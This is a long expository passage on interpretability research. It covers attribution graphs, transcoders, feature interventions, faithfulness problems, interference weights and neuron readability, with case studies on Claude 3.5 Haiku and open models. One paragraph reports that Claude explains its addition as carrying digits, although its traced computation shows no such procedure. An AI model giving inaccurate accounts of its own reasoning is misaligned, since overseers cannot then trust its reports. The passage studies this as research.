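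Suppose a Texas feature receives input from two earlier features. One has an activation of 2.0 and a connection weight of 0.6, so it contributes 1.2. The other has an activation of 0.5 and a weight of −0.4, so it contributes −0.2. An error node adds 0.3 and a constant bias adds 0.1. The total input is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4, and if this exceeds the Texas feature's threshold, the feature's activation is 1.4. The two earlier features explain 1.0 of that. The 0.3 comes from something the CLT failed to capture, and researchers can't trace it further back because error nodes have no inputs.

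Removing the first feature would lower the Texas feature's total input from 1.4 to 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the Texas feature would switch off, so its activation would fall by 1.4 even though the edge is only 1.2. An edge is a source's exact share of the input on this prompt, which can differ from the effect of removing that source.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. For each node, they take the absolute values of the incoming edges and scale them to add up to 1. In the example, ignoring the bias, the first feature has a share of 1.2/1.7, or 71 per cent. If the Texas feature in turn has a 50 per cent share of the output's input, the first feature's influence on the output along this path is 0.71 × 0.5, or about 35 per cent. To add up the paths of every length at once, the researchers put all the shares in a matrix A and compute

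B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Anthropic's researchers prune the graphs to make them easier to read. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20 per cent. Stricter thresholds produce smaller but less complete graphs. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, a lenient setting left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that the graph accounted for all the input to its important nodes. The default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a stricter setting left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

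A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group them. They label each feature by looking at text on which it fires and the tokens it promotes, then merge features that play the same role into a supernode. For example, the small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to different forms and uses of the word "digital", but the researchers treat them as one because only the word's initial D matters for this completion.

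Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because none of the automated methods they tried covered every case. They needed to group features partly because of feature splitting. For example, they found no feature that was active on all twelve of the prompts they collected that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". The diagrams in the 2025 papers therefore depend partly on human judgement, and Ameisen and colleagues call the grouping somewhat subjective.

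### Testing a graph by intervention

A graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They choose a range of layers and compute what the MLP outputs there would be with the altered features. They then hold those outputs fixed and run the later layers, usually with attention patterns still frozen. Adding a feature's direction at every layer instead could count its effect twice, because a change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3.

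Some of these tests are much easier to pass than others. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a token more likely. With attention frozen, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, because the experiment measures nearly the same linear effect as the edge from A to B. The informative test is whether C and the final token also change.

Setting features to zero often barely changes the answer, so the researchers tend to intervene more forcefully, setting them to negative multiples of their original values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that zeroing has little effect because the features capture only part of each mechanism. A successful case study therefore shows that a group of features pushes the model in the predicted direction, but broader tests of faithfulness gave more mixed results.

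### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and say that even the successful cases reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published cases come from that quarter. They are good evidence that certain mechanisms exist, but little evidence of how common those mechanisms are.

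One case is the Dallas question, phrased as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" promote a group labeled "say a capital", which makes the names of capital cities more likely. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both promote "say Austin". A shortcut also operates alongside this two-step route, so the model seems to reason its way to the answer and also partly recall it.

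The team then suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features about the same. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model's answers were no longer capitals.

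In the most telling test, the researchers built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had the same structure, with California features in the middle and "say Sacramento" at the end. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

A model that used only a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should not respond this way. The swap shows that later layers use the state features to choose a capital, even for a state the prompt doesn't suggest. It doesn't show how much the ordinary answer depends on these features rather than on the memorised link. The researchers repeated the swap with other places and had to intervene more strongly when the new place was not a US state. They suggest that such places may fit less naturally into the mechanism.

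### Rhymes and sums

The Dallas graph confirmed a mechanism that researchers could have guessed, but the method also corrected a wrong guess about how the model writes rhymes. Asked for a couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected it to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

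The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up the comparison. Steering affected the final word only when the researchers applied it at the line break. They activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. They found planning features in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the CLT missed the rest or the model doesn't always plan ahead.

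For 36 + 59, the graph shows two calculations in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that promotes sums ending in 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same logic would predict 92, and they caution against reading too much into the exact numbers.

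The model needs features that look up pairs of digits as an intermediate step, because a single feature can't detect only sums of 5 directly from the two numbers. Such a feature's input would be a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, and it would fire when that input exceeded a threshold. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. If the first two inputs are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also fire on a sum of 4 or 6.

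When asked how it had got 95, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph contained no such procedure. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is active in text that isn't about arithmetic, such as citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume.

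A graph for 36 + 59 records one calculation, so understanding how the model adds in general requires combining many graphs. The CLT may offer an alternative because the direct connection between two features through the residual stream doesn't depend on the prompt. But because millions of features share that stream, many pairs have large connection weights even though they are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games.

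Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together made more of the list interpretable. But this correction handles inhibition poorly, because a feature that reliably silences another is rarely active at the same time. Restricting the analysis to features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 worked better. Most connections among these features made sense, and features for sums ending in 5 received input from features for several digit pairs, such as 6 with 9 and 7 with 8.

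### Why attention looks where it does

The graphs failed on many prompts because the method freezes attention patterns. They show what information an attention head moves but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude completes with "Sally". The graph shows the obvious fact that the output depends on the earlier "Sally", but not how the model picked out that word.

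When Claude refused a scrambled, misspelled request for password-stealing software, almost all the nodes on the prompt's words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though an answer may depend on one feature having suppressed another. Researchers can look for suppressed features by comparing two similar prompts, but only if they already suspect that one is involved.

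Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the attention problem in July 2025. To decide where to look, an attention head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position i, and a key vector at each position j that it could look at. The dot product of the two is the attention score:

score = (W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

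A function called softmax then converts the scores for all positions into the weights A_ij, which add up to 1. If an SAE has split x_i and x_j into features, the score also splits into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for biases and errors. A query-side feature with strength f and direction d and a key-side feature with strength g and direction e together contribute f·g·(dᵀ W_QK e). If f is 2, g is 3 and dᵀ W_QK e is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. After softmax, the head's attention to this position is about 20 times larger relative to any other position. If 100 features are active at each position, a single score has 10,000 such pairs, so the researchers list the largest.

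Researchers also need to know which attention heads carry a given edge. This is impractical with transcoder graphs because an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the distance. With ten heads per layer and the option of staying in the residual stream, five layers allow 11⁵ routes, or about 161,000. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge passes through more than one attention layer. This gives up linear effects through the MLP layers, which were the main reason for using transcoders. Two alternatives kept transcoder-style features but accumulated more error from layer to layer, so they chose the SAEs.

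The team could now see how Claude completes the Aunt Sally prompt. At the first "Sally", attention heads attend to the title before the name and record that the previous word was "Aunt". At the final "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular, which leads them to "Sally". To test this, the researchers removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the "Sally" position, but only from the calculation of where selected heads attend. Claude then predicted generic names for aunts.

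The method also helped explain the model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The earlier graph had shown only that the model answered "B" because it attended to "B". The relevant heads attend to features that mark a correct answer. The team could change the model's choice by suppressing those features on option B and activating them on A or C. But they couldn't fully explain how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other words.

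Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. This surprised the researchers, who had expected Claude to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the input to both sets of heads turned "Yes" into "No". The same heads seem to check sums, such as whether 18 + 5 is 23.

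These results fill much of the gap in the original graphs, at least for the cases the team chose. They explain attention scores better than they explain the final attention weights. Softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all the others, so a head may attend to one word mainly because something suppressed the other words' scores. The data include these negative contributions, but in 2025 a person still had to find the important ones by hand.

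### Open tools and replications

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced Circuit Tracer, a public library for building attribution graphs. Participants in the company's fellows programme led the work with Decode Research, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts an interactive version. The library first supported Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model, using per-layer transcoders, and later added CLTs. By August 2025, Neuronpedia also let users test hypotheses by steering features from within a graph.

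That month, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint review of the method. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that several groups had replicated the method and that users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Gemma 2 2B answers the Dallas question much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, using both Texas features and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, CLTs generally gave better graphs than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters, though not dramatically better. In these models too, error nodes often blocked the important paths.

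*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a stricter check, using a task that other researchers had already partly explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons that suppress numbers lower than the starting year's last two digits and promote higher ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 589,824 features, which reached 59 per cent token accuracy with an average of 79 features active, roughly in line with Anthropic's results.

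The graph revealed features that promote larger numbers, without the laborious experiments of the 2023 study, but the overall picture was less clean. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 90. Another had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task, and also fired in phrases such as "pros and cons". Goodfire had selected the features from a single prompt, and combining several prompts might have removed some of the irrelevant ones. A sparse dictionary might also break a general rule into many special cases.

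Other groups have since extended the tools to attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes work by the OpenMOSS group that replaces both attention and MLP layers with sparse features. Since April 2026, Neuronpedia users have been able to build attribution graphs of this kind for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and see which pairs of features make an attention feature attend to a particular position. Circuit Tracer also added support for TopK transcoders that Meta researchers had trained. From May to October 2026, the headline releases in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* were mostly other kinds of tools.

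Circuit tracing may not need a learned dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and use them to trace circuits directly. Neurons are part of the original model, so this approach avoids training a replacement and the risk that the replacement works differently. Researchers still have to work out what each neuron means, which is the problem that led Anthropic to dictionary learning. Ameisen and colleagues also expected graphs built from raw neurons to yield some insight, but in their tests both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed neurons.

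## Whether features and graphs match the model's own computation

Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, and the sorted list doesn't show which method was used. A similar problem arises when researchers replace part of a language model with features. If the replacement reaches the model's answer by a different method, the attribution graph describes the replacement's computation rather than the model's.

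*How far can observation take us* uses the term "observational faithfulness" to mean that a simplified circuit gives the same output as the full model on every input in a chosen set. Faithfulness in the stronger sense also requires the same intermediate steps. The difference matters because developers want to predict what a model will do in situations they haven't tested, and two mechanisms that give the same output on every tested input may give different outputs on others.

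Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers took on this problem without quite noticing when they moved from SAEs to transcoders in 2024. An SAE only describes what an activation contains. That description is valid if the features are interpretable and reconstruct the activation, though it may make the computation hard to follow. A transcoder has to imitate what a layer does, and it can do so accurately, with interpretable features, while using a different method from the layer's. Olah thinks the methods can differ only so much, because each transcoder has to match the original model after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program.

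### A transcoder that memorises

To show that a single step still leaves room for error, Olah used a task with a known solution. The layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

This takes two neurons for each number, and neither depends on the rest of the list. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data easily recovers the true solution.

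Olah then mixed in many copies of one input, p, whose first three numbers are 1 and the rest 0. When p made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The feature detects p and outputs all of it at once. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. When the input is p, p·x is 3, so the feature has a strength of 1 and outputs exactly p. When the input has only one or two nonzero numbers, p·x can't exceed 2, so the feature stays off.

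The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement because the true solution needs three active features on p, while the memorised solution needs only one. The features for the three individual numbers must then stay off on p, and Olah found that they had rotated to do so. For example, a feature that computes x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ gives 0 on p and the correct 0.8 when x₁ is 0.8 and the other two are 0. But if x₂ is 0.6 and the other values stay the same, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.8. Such errors add little to the loss if these combinations are rare in the training data.

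A graph of the transcoder's behaviour on p would show a memory that the original function doesn't have. This memorisation requires both repeated data and a sparsity penalty, and in Olah's tests its extent depended on the product of the two. Real transcoders are trained with a sparsity penalty on ordinary text, which is full of repeated passages such as software licences. But a language model may well have memorised those passages itself, and then a transcoder feature that shows the memory would be correct. Good reconstruction of a passage doesn't show whether the model memorised it or only the transcoder did.

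Olah's proposed remedy compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the absolute-value function at p, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises y₁ by 0.01 and leaves y₂ and y₃ alone. With the memorised feature above, it raises all three by 0.01. So although the two functions give the same output at p, their Jacobians differ, and Olah added a penalty on the difference:

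‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

Here v is a random vector, used because comparing the full Jacobians would take a huge amount of computation and random vectors give an equivalent penalty on average. The penalty removed the memorised feature, although the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated.

It is unclear how well this would work on a language model. A transcoder could match the Jacobian with little sparsity penalty by using features that have large weights but barely activate. An exact match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones that are by-products of superposition. He describes all of this as very preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

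### Cross-layer transcoders and missing steps

The limit Olah describes is looser for a CLT because its features can also write to later layers. In February 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a forum post from a one-week research sprint, argued that training pushes CLTs to use these writes to skip steps in the model's computation.

The team built a two-layer model by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

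e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. The four values add up to 2 when both pairs differ, so i is 1, and to 1 when only one pair differs, so i is 0. The second layer therefore relies on what the first computed.

The team trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. The original model does use the second step, since breaking the link between its layers destroys the answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they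 kept the second step.

The explanation is that the sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder directions, and two directions of length 1 have a combined length of only √2. Suppose that under Anthropic's tanh penalty, a feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of tanh(1), or 0.76. A feature that writes equally strongly to two layers then has a penalty of tanh(1.41), or 0.89, while two separate features have a total penalty of 1.52. Once an early feature is active, having it also write a later result adds much less to the penalty than activating a second feature in the later layer.

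Real language models have no known true circuit to check against, so the evidence for them is indirect. In a CLT for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, which the team trained jointly on the same activations, had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In the team's graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B, every layer contributed comparably to the answer with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with a CLT.

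In one case, per-layer transcoders and the CLT led to different accounts of the same prediction. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer transcoders showed one group of features promoting words about selling and another promoting present-tense verbs in lists. The CLT had no counterpart to the second group, and its graph made the prediction look like a memorised lookup. The verb-list features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

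This is decent evidence that the CLT missed something the model can use, but it doesn't prove that the model uses it in the licence. The team concedes that the CLT could be accurate on this prompt and that the extra structure could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. One commenter suggested that the CLT had just missed a feature in this case. The team replied that the penalty encourages the CLT to miss middle-layer features.

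Another commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for a test of the toy model on values other than 1 and −1. The team liked the idea but wouldn't define faithfulness that way. Two systems could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and their outputs would always be the same. For someone auditing a model, the commenter's standard seems close to sufficient, as long as "unfamiliar" covers every input the model might receive. In practice nobody can test all of those inputs, which is why the intermediate steps matter.

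The team thinks the most promising fix is to add up the decoder lengths layer by layer, so that the penalty for writing to two layers is about twice the penalty for writing to one, but they hadn't tried it. A commenter who tried it on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let each feature write to only the next five layers or so, which would also reduce the compute needed for training but would still allow some skipping.

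Anthropic's results show that CLTs don't skip every step. The graph for the Dallas question contains the Texas step, and swapping in California features confirmed that the original model can use that step. The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues interpreted this path as a shortcut in the model, but a CLT that had partly compressed the two-step route could also produce it.

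### Connections that do no useful work

Even with perfect features, researchers would have trouble interpreting the connections between them, because features that overlap in the residual stream are connected whether or not the connection is useful. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the accidental connections interference weights. The model does compute with them, but they don't improve its predictions and can make them worse.

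In the pentagon from the 2022 toy model, each feature should connect only to itself, because the network's task is to return every feature unchanged. Each also connects to the other four, positively to its neighbours and negatively to the rest. These extra connections exist only because the space is too small, but a researcher who saw only the connections might conclude that the model uses one feature to suppress another.

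In a larger version, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, Olah and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts. The useful connections were strongly positive in both networks, but the interference weights were unrelated between them. They had seen the same pattern when comparing the two one-layer language models from 2023. In a more realistic toy model, useful and accidental connections overlapped in size, so ignoring the small ones isn't enough.

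Removing each connection and measuring the loss would separate the two kinds, but the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features, so thirty million features have 900 trillion ordered pairs. Olah and colleagues say they designed attribution graphs largely to avoid this problem, since a graph for a single prompt leaves out every pair of features that aren't active together. They suspect interference weights may be the main obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general. They also think safety work can probably ignore these weights, but they aren't fully convinced, partly because the weights may help cause adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail).

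In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out all of the connections, about 331 million, among tokens, positions, features and outputs.

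For example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this connection has therefore makes the prediction worse, though it does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it.

The team scored connections in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove a connection, and is negative if the connection does harm. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the output probabilities, whether good or bad, which they estimate as

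½ × the average of Var_p(a)

Here a gives the change the connection makes to each token's score, and the variance weights each token by its probability p. If a connection raises only one token's score, by s, the variance is s²p(1 − p), and the effectiveness is half of that. With s = 1 and a probability of 0.1, the effectiveness is 0.045. With s = 3 and a probability of 0.0001, it is 0.00045. The second connection is three times as strong but only a hundredth as effective, because the token it promotes is so unlikely. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN".

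The team used effectiveness to help explain a feature that fires on newlines in repetitive computer code. The feature's largest positive inputs came from positions in the text, which made no sense. These inputs were misleading because a second set of position inputs, arriving through attention, cancelled most of their variation. The most effective inputs were negative ones from whitespace tokens. Attention gives the feature a signal that the surrounding text is code, and the negative inputs stop it from firing on other kinds of whitespace.

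Across the whole model, the most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, and the best of them had at least ten times the effect of any harmful connection of the same type. Among less effective connections, helpful and harmful ones were mixed. For example, for a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French words, sorting by effectiveness moved irrelevant Arabic-script tokens down the list but left some harmful connections near the top. Sorting hardly mattered for some other features, such as one for Chinese text, whose largest connections were already useful.

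Removing the least effective 70 per cent of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, but left around 100 million connections in a model with 2.9 million parameters. In a random sample, 48 per cent of connections were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90 per cent of the total benefit would take about 8 million connections, or 2.4 per cent of them, and that keeping 99 per cent would take 45 million. They conclude that filtering alone won't yield a readable model, and that researchers need better units than these tokens and features.

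One alternative is to train models in which most weights are zero from the start. Turner and colleagues cite a replication in which Drori found that circuits in such models can be small and interpretable but still misrepresent the computation.

### Quantities that lie on curves

Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity. A set of features can describe the model's mechanism correctly and still break it into far more pieces than necessary. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line.

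In text with a fixed line width, the model has to work out how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit. If a line has 42 characters and the limit is 50, a space and an eight-letter word would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. The model receives only tokens and is not given the limit. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Claude predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

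The researchers found ten features for the current character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, with two active at most counts. The researchers then averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a continuous curve that twists through a six-dimensional subspace containing 95 per cent of their variation. The ten features are like markers along this curve rather than ten separate concepts, and the model can represent a count between two markers by mixing them.

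The shape is a compromise. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Putting them all on a straight line would take one, but then the model couldn't easily single out a particular range of counts. A curve that keeps bending can hold neighbouring counts close together and distant ones apart in only a few dimensions. (A simple linear probe predicts the character count almost perfectly, which could have misled a researcher into thinking that the representation was a straight line.)

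The curve also makes the next step easier to understand. The model represents the line width on a similar curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset. Each of these heads responds strongly when the count is a certain distance short of the width, and several heads with different offsets together estimate how much room is left. Described with separate features, the same operation becomes a large set of pairwise connections. Ten features represent the count, so if ten also represented the width, there would be 100 pairs to examine.

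To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers replaced the part of the activation in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different count. This changed where the model broke the line. Removing the subspace had a large effect only when the next token should have been a newline.

The features were accurate here, and Gurnee and colleagues had made little progress with other techniques until they used the attribution graph to find the right quantities. They call the extra pieces a "complexity tax". The geometric description is simpler, but it took a lot of researcher time and worked because a character count is easy to put on a scale. The equivalent for a concept like deception isn't obvious.

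Labelling each feature separately can also hide what the features do as a group. *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs*, a follow-up, again found SAE features that tracked position in the line, but their automatically generated labels often missed their role in counting.

### Whether neurons were readable after all

All these methods started from the observation that neurons are hard to interpret. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, challenged this view in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had earlier helped establish that view. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* notes that he co-wrote an influential 2020 paper on circuits in vision models and started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically.

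Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in a vision model that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes, though researchers had long taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. The neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. In language models, he describes a neuron that responds to the letters "iy", to "diy" and to "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", but "diy" links the two. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns one pattern and then comes to respond to related ones during training. If he is right, many neurons seemed to mix unrelated things only because nobody had found what those things had in common.

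Neurons in models like Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, can take large negative values as well as large positive ones. In a preliminary audit of that model, he counts each end as a separate "neuron pole". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A neuron with two unrelated functions, one at each end, would count as two poles with one function each.

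The figure is not directly comparable with earlier ones. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, on GPT-2 XL. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7 per cent of the model's 307,200 neurons. With modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The model is the same, but the tools have changed, and the standard for interpreting a neuron may have changed too.

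A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November with more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The researchers collected text on which each neuron fires, and also traced which earlier parts of the model drive it and which later parts use its output. They then grouped each neuron's firings by the role they play. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

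AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways. Given the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles the neuron's subject. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation at each token. Replacing the neuron's activations with the predicted values undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron, at least where it fires strongly. Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

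A neuron with several unrelated meanings can seem to have only one when judged by its strongest activations, as happened in the 2022 toy networks. To test how much weaker activations matter, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the mixture-of-experts layers on each pass. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, which suggests that most weak activations matter little on ordinary text. An average over ordinary text is weaker evidence about rare behaviour, which a safety check would be looking for. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

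Other researchers disagreed about how much had changed. An OpenAI employee suggested that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look mixed. He also worries that a correct description of each neuron wouldn't reveal what neurons do in combination. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The same objection applies to dictionary features. Neither news report quotes a reply from Anthropic.

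Readable neurons would spare researchers the doubts about trained replacements, but researchers would still have to trace how thousands of neurons combine. Superposition could also remain if every neuron had a single meaning. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that overlap between features is a separate phenomenon from neurons having mixed meanings. All of a model's neurons write to a residual stream that has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, so their effects must overlap there. The connection from "IN" to "utions" involves only tokens and the residual stream, without neurons or learned features. Two months before Cammarata's essay, Turner and colleagues wrote that they hoped this kind of evidence would convince people whatever they thought the right units were.

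In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, doesn't expect neurons to be enough either. He describes MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to need other tools for attention and the residual stream. For the residual stream, he favours methods that find a small subspace for each concept instead of a single direction. These methods would suit curved representations, such as the one Claude uses for character count.

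## Features compared with simpler methods on practical tasks

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check a feature dictionary against it. They have mostly relied on indirect measures, such as how accurately an SAE rebuilds activations and how easily people can explain its features. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a more demanding test. They reasoned that if SAEs are going to support ambitious safety work one day, they should already make something possible that was difficult before. The team therefore compared SAEs with simple methods on a downstream task, meaning one that can be described without mentioning interpretability.

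For detecting a concept, the usual rival is a linear probe. It computes w·x + b from the activation x, and training on labelled examples sets w and b so that the result is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of a few features:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_k f_k + b

Researchers had reason to expect an SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar text, even though it has less information. An activation has thousands of coordinates, so a linear probe can rely on accidental patterns in its training examples. If all the harmless examples are questions, it can learn to detect question marks. A probe limited to five features should be more likely to use the relevant ones, provided the dictionary contains them.

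Most of these comparisons use AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1.

### Detecting harmful requests

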